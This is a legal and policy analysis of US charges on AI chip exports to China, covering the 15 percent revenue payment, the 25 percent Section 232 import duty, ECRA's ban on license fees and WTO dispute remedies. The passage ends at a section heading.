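# Can a government lawfully charge for exports of controlled AI chips?

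## What an export levy on AI chips is and which laws govern it

An export levy on AI chips is a payment that a government collects on advanced computer chips because they are going abroad. It can be an export levy whether the government calls it a tax, a fee or a share of the seller's revenue. In August 2025, the United States said it would take 15 percent of what two American chip designers, Nvidia and AMD, earned from certain chips sold in China (the 15 percent payment). In January 2026, it imposed a 25 percent import tariff on more powerful chips that pass through the United States on their way to China (the 25 percent duty). The United States had restricted sales of all these chips to China on security grounds, so a charge on them raises questions of export control law, tax law and trade law.

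### The chips and the reasons for controlling them

An AI accelerator is a chip built to do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. During training, a model learns to recognize patterns in large amounts of data. Using the trained model afterward is called inference. Both stages require enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions, and an accelerator does many of them at the same time. The best-known accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were developed from chips for drawing images on screens. Training is often the most computing-intensive part of building a model, according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) compiled for Congress.

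Nvidia's H100 chip cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, and a frontier AI project needs tens or hundreds of thousands of such chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. An order of 100,000 at that price comes to $3.4 billion, and a 25 percent levy on it would raise $850 million.

TSMC makes nearly all leading accelerators, including those that American firms design, mostly in Taiwan. US export controls still apply to them. Foreign-made goods fall under US rules if they contain more than a minimal share of American content, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips Sold to China* (2026). Since 2020, the rules have also covered some chips that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment. A chip shipped directly from Taiwan to China can therefore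 need an American license.

Governments control these exports because AI accelerators are "dual-use" goods, with both civilian and military applications. The US statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), targets exports that could add significantly to another country's military potential. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), American officials have worried in particular about China's policy of using commercial advances for military purposes, and have wanted to keep a lead in AI. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the controls are only incidentally about semiconductors and that their real object is access to the computing power behind advanced AI.

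Some critics argue that export controls push China to build its own chip industry, and that continued sales would keep Chinese firms dependent on American suppliers. Others answer that sales fill gaps China cannot yet fill itself, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Chinese policy was already seeking self-reliance. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power. A levy collects nothing on smuggled chips because it applies only to licensed sales.

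### From application to decision

An export control forbids sending listed goods abroad without government permission, usually for security reasons. An export license grants that permission for a named buyer or country. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, issues licenses under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, a part of the federal export regulations, sets out the steps.

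The 90-day review period begins when BIS enters a complete application in its electronic system. BIS has nine of those days to check how the exporter has classified the goods, ask for anything missing, and either decide the case itself or send it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. They have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the law behind them. One that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection.

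If the reviewing departments disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides within 14 days. A department that objects has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which votes within 11 days. It can appeal that decision within five days to the Export Administration Review Board, under the Secretary of Commerce, which also has 11 days. If a department still disagrees, its head has five days to take the case to the president. The time limits for the whole process add up to 90 days, but a case can run longer because the clock stops while BIS checks on the buyer, waits for a foreign government's assurances, or negotiates conditions with the exporter.

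If BIS intends to refuse a license, it gives the exporter its reasons and 20 days to respond. The refusal becomes final 45 days after the notice unless BIS reverses its decision, and the exporter then has another 45 days to appeal. BIS can also revoke a license without notice after granting it.

In fiscal 2023, BIS handled nearly 38,000 applications, took 38 days on average and approved 85 percent of them, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. In 2025, soon after the new administration took office, licensing officers were told to stop processing applications altogether, and the pause lasted months. Congress has done little to prevent this. The U.S. Code includes a nonbinding "sense of Congress" that licensing should be consistent with the procedures of a 1995 executive order.

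An application's chances depend heavily on the review standard. Under a presumption of denial, BIS is likely to refuse the application, and some lawyers regard this standard as effectively a ban. Under case-by-case review, BIS weighs each application on its merits. In January 2026, BIS moved accelerators up to the level of Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. According to the law firm Pillsbury, applicants must now show that American customers have enough supply and that shipments to China and Macau do not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. They must also show that an independent American laboratory has tested samples in the United States and that the buyer has no military use for the chips.

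That more lenient standard covers only exports from the United States. A chip shipped directly from Taiwan to China is still subject to the presumption of denial, so the seller has to bring it into the United States first, where an import tariff can apply.

The regulation requires no payment at any step from filing to decision. Officials consider the goods, their use, the reliability of the parties and any intelligence about them. A levy is not part of this procedure, so it needs a separate legal basis.

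### Five kinds of charge

A government can seek money from chip exports at different times and under different names. The examples in the table are invented, except for the two American charges.

| Charge | What the payer pays for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export duty | Taking goods out of the country | A government collects 10 percent of the value of every accelerator that leaves its ports. |
| License fee | Filing an application or receiving a license | An exporter sends $1,000 with each application. |
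| Share of revenue | Keeping the proceeds of a foreign sale | Under the 15 percent payment, a seller owes 15 cents on each dollar of Chinese sales of the H20, an Nvidia chip. |
| Import duty on goods for onward sale | Bringing in goods that will soon leave again | The 25 percent duty falls on an H200 that arrives from Taiwan for testing and then goes to China. |
| User fee | A government service, at roughly its cost | A state laboratory bills an exporter $5,000 for testing a shipment. |

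Suppose a firm sells 1,000 accelerators to a foreign buyer at $20,000 each, for $20 million in all. A 25 percent export duty raises $5 million. So does a 25 percent share of revenue, and so does a 25 percent import duty if customs officers value the chips at their sale price. Lawyers call these charges ad valorem because they are set as a percentage of the goods' value, so each charge doubles if the price doubles. A laboratory's $5,000 bill for testing the chips would stay the same, because testing an expensive chip takes no more work than testing a cheap one. Whether a "fee" rises with the price of the goods is therefore a good first test of whether it is really the price of a service.

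An export duty, a revenue share and a duty on goods in transit can all cost the seller the same $5 million, but the law treats them differently. A statute that gives the president power over imports may authorize a tariff on them, while the Export Clause of the US Constitution forbids a tax on exports. World trade rules also treat import and export duties differently. Much of the argument over the American charges is therefore about whether a court should judge a payment by its form or its effect.

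### National courts and the World Trade Organization

A charge on chip exports must comply with two bodies of law, which differ in who can challenge the charge and in what happens if the government loses.

The national law that governs a levy consists of statutes and the constitution. Officials may collect money only if a statute authorizes it, and a constitution can forbid some charges even if the legislature approves them. National courts can declare a charge unlawful under either, but only if someone it injures sues. In February 2026, for example, the US Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that a statute on economic emergencies did not authorize the president to impose a set of tariffs.

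International trade law binds states. Its main agreement on goods is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the World Trade Organization (WTO) administers. Only member governments can bring claims at the WTO, so a chip company that objects to a foreign levy has to persuade its own government to take up the case. A Chinese data center that pays more for its accelerators would likewise need the Chinese government to bring a claim.

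The WTO's older guide *A unique contribution* describes how a dispute should run. The governments must first hold talks for up to 60 days. If these fail, the complaining government asks the Dispute Settlement Body, on which all members sit, to appoint a panel of three or sometimes five independent experts. The panel takes written and oral argument and normally reports within six months on whether the measure breaks WTO rules. Its report becomes binding unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. A losing government that does not change its policy within a reasonable time must negotiate compensation. If they can't agree, the winner can obtain permission to retaliate, usually by withdrawing trade benefits. No WTO body can strike down a national charge or order a refund to the company that paid it.

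At the WTO, a government can block the first request for a dispute panel but not the second. On 24 November 2026, the United States blocked Brazil's first request for a panel on additional US duties, which include one of 25 percent on most Brazilian products. Brazil had asked for the panel after talks failed in September, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), and it can now ask again.

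The harder obstacle is the appeal stage, which follows the panel's ruling. Either side may appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing court with seven seats. Three of its members hear each case and can uphold, modify or reverse the panel's findings. The United States has refused for years to let the WTO fill the vacancies, and since 11 December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear an appeal. The United States argues that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that WTO members never agreed to. At the November meeting, 132 WTO members proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the seats, and the United States again declined.

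A government that loses before a WTO panel can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear cases. Lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". The United States made one in 2026, after a panel ruled on 30 January against tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act (Naidu 2026, *Into the Void*). Some WTO members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, call this arrangement a stopgap and expect the Appellate Body to stay out of action for years. A complaint against an American chip levy could thus succeed before a panel without producing a ruling that the United States has to obey.

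### Why legality matters for chip controls

Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling the chips and data centers it needs. The case for it rests on the hardware being physical. Developers can easily copy data, algorithms and trained models, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can detect large clusters of chips, measure their computing power and keep them from particular users. Control is also easier because so few firms make the chips. Governments can use this control to see who is building powerful systems, direct resources toward some projects and away from others, and enforce rules. Export controls are the most developed form of compute governance.

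Controls of this kind need time to work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposals for chips that would meter their own use, so that inspectors could verify compliance with a treaty on AI. It gives estimates of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough of the new chips are in service. The total of five and a half to eight years is longer than one presidential term, and Ansari warns that the concentration of chip manufacturing that makes the plan possible may not last much longer than that. Even a control that doesn't depend on such chips does little if it changes every few months.

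A levy that may be unlawful makes the underlying export control less stable. If a court strikes down the payment, officials who granted licenses on condition of it must either allow the exports without payment or stop them, at a time set by the court. Some former US officials have also objected that the government was trading national security decisions for revenue. A government that sells exceptions will find it harder to persuade a court or its allies that the control was about security. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) calls for public rulemaking and judicial review as safeguards against abuse of these powers, and a privately negotiated payment offers neither.

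An unlawful charge may still last, because the companies that pay it may prefer paying to losing their licenses, and the WTO's appeals are frozen. Legality and durability are therefore separate questions. The law still matters, since a later Congress or president can end a charge even if no court has ruled against it, and a charge without firm legal footing is easier to end.

### The order of the questions

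Judging a particular charge starts with who pays, how much, on which goods and when. The statute comes next, because a charge that no law authorizes fails without any need to consider the constitution. The constitution follows, since it can invalidate even a charge that the legislature has approved. The next question is who has the right to sue. World trade rules come after national law, along with the promises some countries made, on joining the WTO or in later agreements, not to tax exports. The security defense comes after those rules because it excuses a breach, so a breach must be established first. The last question is which form of charge, if any, would pass all these tests and outlast the government that introduced it.

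## Establishing the facts of a charge: the American 15 percent payment and 25 percent duty

Judging a charge on chip exports requires seven facts: who pays, what triggers the payment, the base (the amount the percentage applies to), the rate, where officials collect the money, what the payer gets in return, and which document creates the obligation. A statute usually supplies all seven for an ordinary tax, but for the two American charges they are scattered across presidential announcements, a proclamation, a licensing regulation and, since December 2026, the sworn testimony of two Nvidia executives. That testimony contradicts 2025 press reports on one important point.

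### The 15 percent payment

In April 2025, the Trump administration barred Nvidia from shipping the H20 to China. Nvidia had designed the chip specifically to be weak enough to comply with earlier American restrictions. By July, the administration had reversed the ban. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced in Beijing that the company had its license and would start selling the chip, and AMD was to export its MI308 as well, according to Geopolitechs' *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*.

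The payment became public in August. Cameron (2026) describes it as an agreement by Nvidia and AMD to share 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China with the government.

Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, described it differently under oath on December 2, 2026. He told two House committees that the administration had "expressed an intent or expectation" that Nvidia would pay, and that Nvidia declined because there was "no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing". Nvidia shipped a small number of H20s and did not pay the 15 percent on them. Gooding's *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* also reports Teter's legal reasons, that ECRA bars fees for export licenses and that the Constitution bars taxes on exports.

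Although Teter, as Nvidia's lawyer, had a motive to deny that the company paid an unlawful charge, he was under oath, and a Treasury record of any payment would expose a false answer. The two accounts may also both be true, since Nvidia could have gone along with a figure in August and then waited for a rule that never came. Teter could speak only for Nvidia, so his testimony doesn't establish whether AMD paid anything.

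The 15 percent payment had a rate, two named chips and two expected payers, but few other terms. Nobody published a definition of "revenue", which matters when a seller gives discounts or sells chips together with networking equipment. Nvidia had no due date and no form to file. The government's practical means of enforcing payment was its control over the licenses.

### How the rate became 25 percent

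*What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026) reports that Huang decided in December 2025 to seek licenses for the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. Trump met Huang at the White House on December 3. Teter called the meeting the only time he had spoken with Trump as Nvidia's general counsel, and testified that the administration wanted more money for the Treasury from H200 sales.

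Huang testified on December 1, 2026, a day before Teter. He said that Trump first asked for 50 percent of the proceeds, Huang suggested 15, and Trump decided on 25, which Huang accepted. Huang told the lawmakers that Nvidia would have liked a lower figure but valued the chance to sell in a market he put at about $100 billion a year. Asked about a possible sale of Blackwell chips, a more advanced generation than the H200, he said Nvidia would "of course comply" with the same 25 percent fee. His condition for such charges, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026), was that the government should enact the rule through proper procedures and apply it to the whole industry.

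Teter's version sounds less like haggling. As Gooding reports it, Trump was "casting around", asking how an additional fee of 5, 10, 15 or 25 percent would affect Nvidia's business, and Huang explained the commercial consequences. The difference could matter to a court, because in Huang's version the two men bargained over the price of a permission, while in Teter's the president consulted an affected company before choosing a rate. In both versions, the president discussed percentages with a seller before any legal instrument for collecting them existed.

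On December 8, Trump announced that the administration would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The administration still needed a legal way to collect the fee. *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports an account by Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. According to Meeks, Teter warned that giving the government a share of the proceeds directly had no legal basis, and the administration then devised a tariff.

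Meeks is a critic of the administration and was summarizing another person's testimony, but the dates fit the account. On December 22, two weeks after the announcement, the secretary of commerce sent Trump a report recommending an immediate 25 percent import tariff on a very narrow category of chips.

### The proclamation that created the duty

Trump signed Proclamation 11002 on January 14, 2026, and the duty took effect at 12:01 a.m. the next day. The Federal Register published the full text as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). Trump acted under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president adjust imports that threaten national security. He cited dependence on foreign factories as the threat, and the word "China" does not appear in the proclamation. The United States uses about a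 quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs.

The duty covers very few products. An annex defines them by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers therefore scores 4,800. The annex also counts memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chip exchanges data with its memory. A chip owes the duty if it falls into either of two bands:

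- a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second;
- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second.

The H200 falls in the lower performance band and the MI325X in the upper one, and Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act* lists both as subject to the duty. The H20's performance is too low for either band. The 25 percent duty therefore did not change the 15 percent payment, because the two charges apply to different goods.

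The duty also applies to products that contain a covered chip. An importer of a server built around H200s pays 25 percent on the server, so the duty can fall on memory, casing and other parts that are not controlled for security reasons.

Trump exempted most American uses. Importers owe nothing on chips for:

- large US data centers;
- repairs, and research and development, in the United States;
- startups;
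- consumer products and civil industry, outside data centers;
- the public sector.

The secretary of commerce can also exempt any other use that helps the domestic technology supply chain. The duty therefore applies mainly to chips bound for other countries, but some domestic buyers could also owe it. The data center exemption covers only facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, so an established company importing H200s for a 20-megawatt site would have to qualify for another exemption or pay the duty. That possibility supports the government's argument that the duty is a real import tariff, though the argument would be stronger if many domestic buyers were paying.

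The duty applies on "entry for consumption", the customs term for clearing goods into the American market, whether a chip then stays in the country or leaves again. Customs law ordinarily refunds nearly all of the duty on imported goods that later leave, a refund known as drawback, but Trump ruled out drawback for this duty. Without that exclusion, a seller could recover most of the duty on every H200 sent on to China. Trump has also ruled out drawback for Section 232 tariffs on steel and aluminum, so the exclusion alone does not prove that exports were the target.

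The 25 percent duty would not apply to a chip made entirely in the United States, even if its maker sold it to China, because the chip would not be imported. That exception is small for now because most accelerators come from Taiwan, but it distinguishes the duty from a general tax on chip exports.

### The licensing rule that sends the chips through the United States

Chips bound for China pass through the United States, and so are subject to the duty, because of the move to case-by-case license review. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made that change in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, the same day as the duty. BIS issued the rule without advance notice or public comment, as ECRA allows.

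The easier review covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if they were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The applicant must certify nine things. Some are that exports will not delay orders from customers in the United States or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for them. Others require the buyer to screen its own customers and describe the physical security of its site. If the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant must list the intended remote users from China and six other countries. Models trained on the chips may go to users not disclosed in the license only if BIS agrees.

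BIS's introduction to the rule measures the 50 percent volume cap in shipments of the product, while the binding text measures it in total processing performance (TPP) and compares total exports with total American sales since the product's launch. The results are identical for a single model with fixed specifications, since every chip has the same TPP. Both versions also lead to an odd result for a chip designed only for China, which has no American sales and therefore a cap of zero.

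The independent laboratory that tests samples from each shipment must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in a press release that the purpose of the testing was to verify "performance and security", but the rule only requires the laboratory to confirm the chip's technical capabilities and functions, such as its processing performance and memory bandwidth, and does not require it to look for security flaws.

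The rule requires the laboratory to test the chips "in the customs territory of the United States", which closes an obvious way around the tariff. If BIS had required only testing on American soil, a seller might have used a foreign-trade zone, a site inside the country that customs law treats as outside it for duty purposes. Chips could then have arrived from Taiwan, been tested and left for China without entry for consumption. BIS did not explain the phrase, and the rule does not mention the duty, so the connection between the testing requirement and the tariff is an inference.

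Together, the two documents produce this sequence:

1. The seller applies for a license, and BIS approves it.
2. The chips arrive from Taiwan, and the importer pays 25 percent of their customs value.
3. The laboratory tests a sample and certifies the result, which the seller sends to BIS.
4. The chips leave for China, and the importer gets none of the duty back.

Lawyers can read the arrangement as an import tariff followed by a separate licensing decision, or as a single charge on exports to China that the government collects at import. Each document taken alone supports the first reading, while the December announcement supports the second.

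The duty and the payment compare as follows.

| Fact | 15 percent payment | 25 percent duty |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Nvidia and AMD, as sellers | The importer |
| Trigger | A sale of H20 or MI308 chips to China | Entry of a covered chip into the American market |
| Base | Revenue, with no published definition | Customs value of the imported article |
| Rate | 15 percent | 25 percent |
| Place of collection | None fixed | US customs, at import |
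| What the payer gets | Permission to resume sales | Release of the goods into the United States, where testing for a China license can take place |
| Document | None, only an announcement | Proclamation 11002 |

The 25 percent duty buys no license, and no laboratory test either, since the laboratory collects its own fee.

### Who wrote the license conditions

A seller to China mainly wants the license, and its terms were also open to negotiation. In early 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary who heads BIS, sent Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, draft security conditions for H200 sales. Teter passed them to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, collected their edits and presented their position on a call with several US agencies, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed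 Interview* (2026). The committee's Republican majority condemned this as letting Chinese military companies help write American security rules. Consulting buyers about terms they must obey is harder to defend when the terms exist to restrain them than in ordinary commerce, where it is common.

Evans reports that Teter could not recall whether the final licenses required inspections after delivery, and knew of no checks by Nvidia inside China on where the shipped H200s had ended up. This bears on what the government can claim to provide in return for its 25 percent. The documents provide for testing a chip's performance before it leaves, and a private laboratory does the testing.

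### Licenses and shipments

On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released files showing that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese firms, as Cameron reports. Teter testified that Nvidia shipped relatively few of those chips before shipments stopped, and BigGo Finance attributes the minimal sales to controls in both Washington and Beijing.

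Chinese reluctance had been visible from the start. On the day BIS released its rule, Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, thought China was "rejecting" the H200. Since mid-November 2026, Washington has again tightened its controls, including on data centers abroad that rent computing power to Chinese users.

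The number of licenses is therefore a poor guide to revenue, because importers owe the duty when they clear the chips, not when BIS grants a license. If all 580,000 chips had entered at an assumed customs value of $20,000 each, the duty would have come to $2.9 billion. It can have raised only a fraction of that on the small number Nvidia actually shipped. The proclamation created a separate tariff code, 9903.79.01, for chips that owe the duty, and importers have to identify them on their customs documents, according to *Section 232 Import Duties* by the customs broker Willson International. Customs records under that code would show actual receipts and how much of the money came from chips that stayed in the country.

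At the license figure of 580,000 H200s, the 50 percent volume cap would require Nvidia to have shipped about 1.16 million to customers in the United States.

### A worked example: 1,000 chips

Suppose an American company sells 1,000 H200-class chips to a Chinese buyer for $30,000 each. It imports them from Taiwan at a declared value of $20,000 each, and a laboratory charges $200 to test each chip. These figures are invented.

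| Charge | Calculation | Amount | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent of revenue | 15% of $30 million | $4.5 million | 15% |
| 25 percent of revenue | 25% of $30 million | $7.5 million | 25% |
| 25 percent import duty | 25% of $20 million | $5 million | 16.7% |
| Testing | 1,000 × $200 | $0.2 million | 0.7% |

The announced 25 percent raises a third less money as a duty than it would as a share of revenue. Sampling would cut the testing bill further, to $10,000 if the laboratory tested 50 chips.

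The duty depends on the declared value, which the importer cannot simply choose. Trump's proclamation set a rate but no special method of valuation, so the ordinary rules in section 402 of the Tariff Act of 1930 apply. Customs value is normally the price that the buyer pays for goods "when sold for exportation to the United States". The $30,000 sale is for export to China, so its price would not ordinarily count. The relevant price would come from an earlier sale, such as the American company's purchase from its supplier in Taiwan.

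That price can lawfully be much lower than the final one. The statute adds to it the value of some of the help that a buyer gives a foreign manufacturer, including free materials, tools and design work done abroad, but not design work done in the United States. A chip's design accounts for much of what the final customer pays for, so if engineers did that work in California, its value may never be included in the amount on which the duty is charged.

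Some imports involve no sale to the United States, for example when a company moves its own stock from a warehouse in Taiwan. Customs officers then look at the price of identical or similar goods, and if they find none, they work back from an American resale price or up from the cost of production. When the buyer and the supplier belong to the same corporate group, officers can reject a price that the relationship has distorted.

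A 25 percent duty raises the same amount as a 15 percent revenue share when the declared value is 60 percent of the sale price, which is $18,000 in this example. Below that value, the newer duty costs the seller less than the revenue share would have.

The charges also affect the price differently when a seller passes them on to the buyer. Suppose the company wants to keep $30 million after paying the government. Under a 25 percent revenue share, it would have to charge the buyer $40 million, because the government also takes a quarter of the price increase, and its payment would rise to $10 million. Under the import duty, it would charge $35 million and still pay $5 million, as long as the declared value did not change.

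## Checking whether a statute authorizes the charge

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to "lay and collect Taxes, Duties, Imposts and Excises". Presidents and agencies can therefore collect money only if a statute lets them. Trump relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act for the 25 percent duty. He issued no legal instrument for the 15 percent payment, so anyone defending it has to find a statute that authorizes it and show that ECRA's ban on license fees doesn't prohibit it.

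### Fees for services and taxes for revenue

The Independent Offices Appropriation Act of 1952 gives agencies general permission to charge for their services. The Supreme Court limited that permission in *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974). The Federal Communications Commission had tried to recover the cost of regulating cable television by charging cable companies 30 cents a year per subscriber. The Court held that the act allowed only a fee based on the value of the service to the company paying it, so the commission could not also bill the companies for work that benefits the public. The Court read the act narrowly because a wider reading would have meant that Congress had given an agency the power to tax.

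On this view, a fee pays for something the payer asked for and received, while a tax raises money for the government's general use. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, classifies the 15 percent payment as a tax. The size of the payment supports that, because it rises with the price of the chips while the work of reviewing a license does not.

A charge can be lawful even if it is a tax, because Congress can let the executive branch set taxes. In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline* (1989), the Supreme Court explained that its 1974 ruling requires Congress to make its intention clear when it gives officials that power. A defender of either chip charge therefore needs clear statutory language.

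### The ban on license fees

ECRA clearly forbids charging for an export license. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4815(c), "No fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. The ban also covers other requests under the export regulations. BIS therefore could not collect even a $1,000 filing fee that matched its costs, although the 1952 act might otherwise have allowed one.

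Before ECRA, the Export Administration Act of 1979 already barred fees for submitting or processing an export license application. Congress repealed most of that act in 2018, as the U.S. Code's *Export Administration* records, and put the present ban into ECRA as part of the same law. The new version added the word "consideration" and extended the ban beyond license applications. Neither version mentions customs duties.

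No court appears to have interpreted the ban, according to the Congressional Research Service, so its scope depends on how judges read "in connection with".

On a narrow reading, the ban covers only what BIS might bill for handling an application. Submission, processing and consideration are all steps in that handling, and Congress could have written "in connection with any export" if it had wanted a broader ban. The 25 percent duty also does not depend on an application. A company that imports an H200 for a domestic use outside the exemptions owes the duty without applying for an export license, and a seller whose license BIS revokes after the chips arrive gets no refund.

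On a broad reading, the ban covers any payment the government demands as the price of a license, whichever statute it uses to collect the money. The sentence in ECRA does not limit the ban to money collected by BIS or any other particular agency, and considering an application includes deciding whether to approve it. Dong argues that the government just moved collection from licensing to customs. The duty and the easier license review took effect on the same day and both cover the H200 and the MI325X, which helps that argument.

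Under the narrow reading, a president could charge any amount for a license by having another department send the bill, so the ban would prevent almost nothing. Without a limit, the broad reading would cover the private laboratory's invoice for testing chips, and perhaps a steel tariff on parts for a machine that its maker later exports under license. A court could avoid both results by asking whether the government would have granted the license without the payment. The table applies the narrow reading, and the broad reading with that limit, to five charges.

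| Charge | Narrow reading | Broad reading with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| BIS filing fee of $1,000 | Barred | Barred |
| The 15 percent payment | Outside the ban, but still in need of a statute | Barred |
| The 25 percent duty on an H200 bound for China | Allowed if Section 232 authorizes it | Probably barred |
| The 25 percent duty on an H200 for an American buyer without an exemption | Allowed if Section 232 authorizes it | Allowed if Section 232 authorizes it |
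| Steel tariff on parts of a machine later exported under license | Allowed | Allowed |

The 15 percent payment has no legal basis on either reading. If it is a fee for a license, ECRA forbids it. If the government argues that it is not a fee because it pays for no service, it becomes a tax, which Congress must authorize.

The duty is a closer case. Its defenders can point out that Congress did not write the ban to override other statutes, and that judges try to give effect to both laws when two overlap. A court could give effect to both by leaving the duty in place for chips that stay in the United States and barring it for chips licensed for export to China. That ruling would cancel the charge on the sales that the December 2025 announcement was about.

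### Whether a company's agreement can replace a statute

Another possible defense of the 15 percent payment is that Nvidia and AMD agreed to it. According to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*, Trump told reporters in August 2025 that he had asked Huang for 20 percent, settled on 15, and "negotiated a little deal". A BIS official added that the licenses did not list the payment as a condition. On that account, the companies paid voluntarily, outside the licensing process, and were not charged a fee.

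Trump's words make this hard to believe. He said he had told Huang, "I want you to pay us as a country something", and explained that he was releasing Nvidia from the export restrictions. Thea Kendler, who ran export licensing at the Commerce Department under President Biden, called the legal authority "murky" even if the payments were side deals.

Officials have only the powers that Congress gives them, so a company's consent, even if genuine, cannot make up for missing statutory authority. A company can waive its own rights, but the rule that Congress controls taxation also protects Congress and the public. If consent were enough, any agency could raise money without a vote by selling permits to willing buyers.

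In *Clapp v. United States* (1954), the Maritime Commission had charged sellers for permission to sell ships to foreign buyers. The federal Court of Claims held that the sellers could recover their money because no statute authorized the charge. They had chosen to pay rather than lose their sales, much as a chip company might.

Federal law lets the Treasury accept gifts of money to reduce the public debt, so Nvidia could donate 15 percent of its Chinese revenue. But a payment made in return for a license is not a gift, and a company that can keep its license without paying owes nothing. Nvidia seems to have treated the payment as optional, since Teter testified that it shipped some H20s and declined to pay.

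Agreeing to a fee does affect whether anyone sues. Peter Harrell, a former National Security Council official, told Export Compliance Daily that he did not expect Nvidia and AMD to sue over something they had "agreed" to, but that other exporters would eventually sue if such fees became routine. The argument from agreement does not apply to the 25 percent duty, which an importer owes whether or not it consents.

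### How Section 232 works

Section 232 gives the president power over imports only after a set procedure:

1. The secretary of commerce opens an investigation. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 232 Investigations*, the secretary can do this alone, at the request of another department head, or on an application from an interested party.
2. Within 270 days, the secretary reports to the president on whether an article is entering the country "in such quantities or under such circumstances" that it threatens to impair national security.
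3. The president has 90 days to decide whether to agree with the finding and what to do about it.
4. If the president agrees, he can act to "adjust the imports" so that they no longer threaten national security. He may negotiate with other countries, and he can take other measures if they reach no agreement within 180 days.

The chip duty followed these steps. The secretary opened the investigation in April 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) invited public comments on imports of semiconductors, chipmaking equipment, and derivative products. The secretary reported on December 22, within the 270-day limit, and Trump acted 23 days later. The statute also treats national security broadly, requiring officials to consider the link between the country's economic welfare and its security. A challenge to the procedure or to the claim that chips matter for security would probably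 fail.

Section 232 does not use the word "tariff" in its grant of power to adjust imports, but the Supreme Court settled in 1976 that it allows charges. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG*, states and energy companies challenged President Ford's decision to raise the fees on licenses to import oil, arguing that the president could limit the quantity of imports but could not charge for them. The Court held that the power to adjust imports includes "monetary exactions", meaning fees and duties.

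The justices also made clear that the ruling did not approve every presidential action with some remote effect on imports. An oil license fee affects imports directly by raising their price. The government can cite *Algonquin* to show that a payment for a license may be lawful under Section 232, but that case involved licenses to import oil. The disputed question about chips is whether the government may use the same power to charge for exports.

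In February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorize tariffs. IEEPA lets the president "regulate" imports and exports during a declared emergency. The Court contrasted it with Section 232, which it described as a law that does authorize duties. That description supports the 25 percent duty by confirming that Section 232 tariffs are lawful as a class. The ruling weakens the legal case for the 15 percent payment, because IEEPA was the most obvious remaining law that might have authorized it. IEEPA uses the same verb for imports and exports, so a court that excludes charges on imports would have little reason to allow charges on exports.

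### Whether the duty adjusts imports

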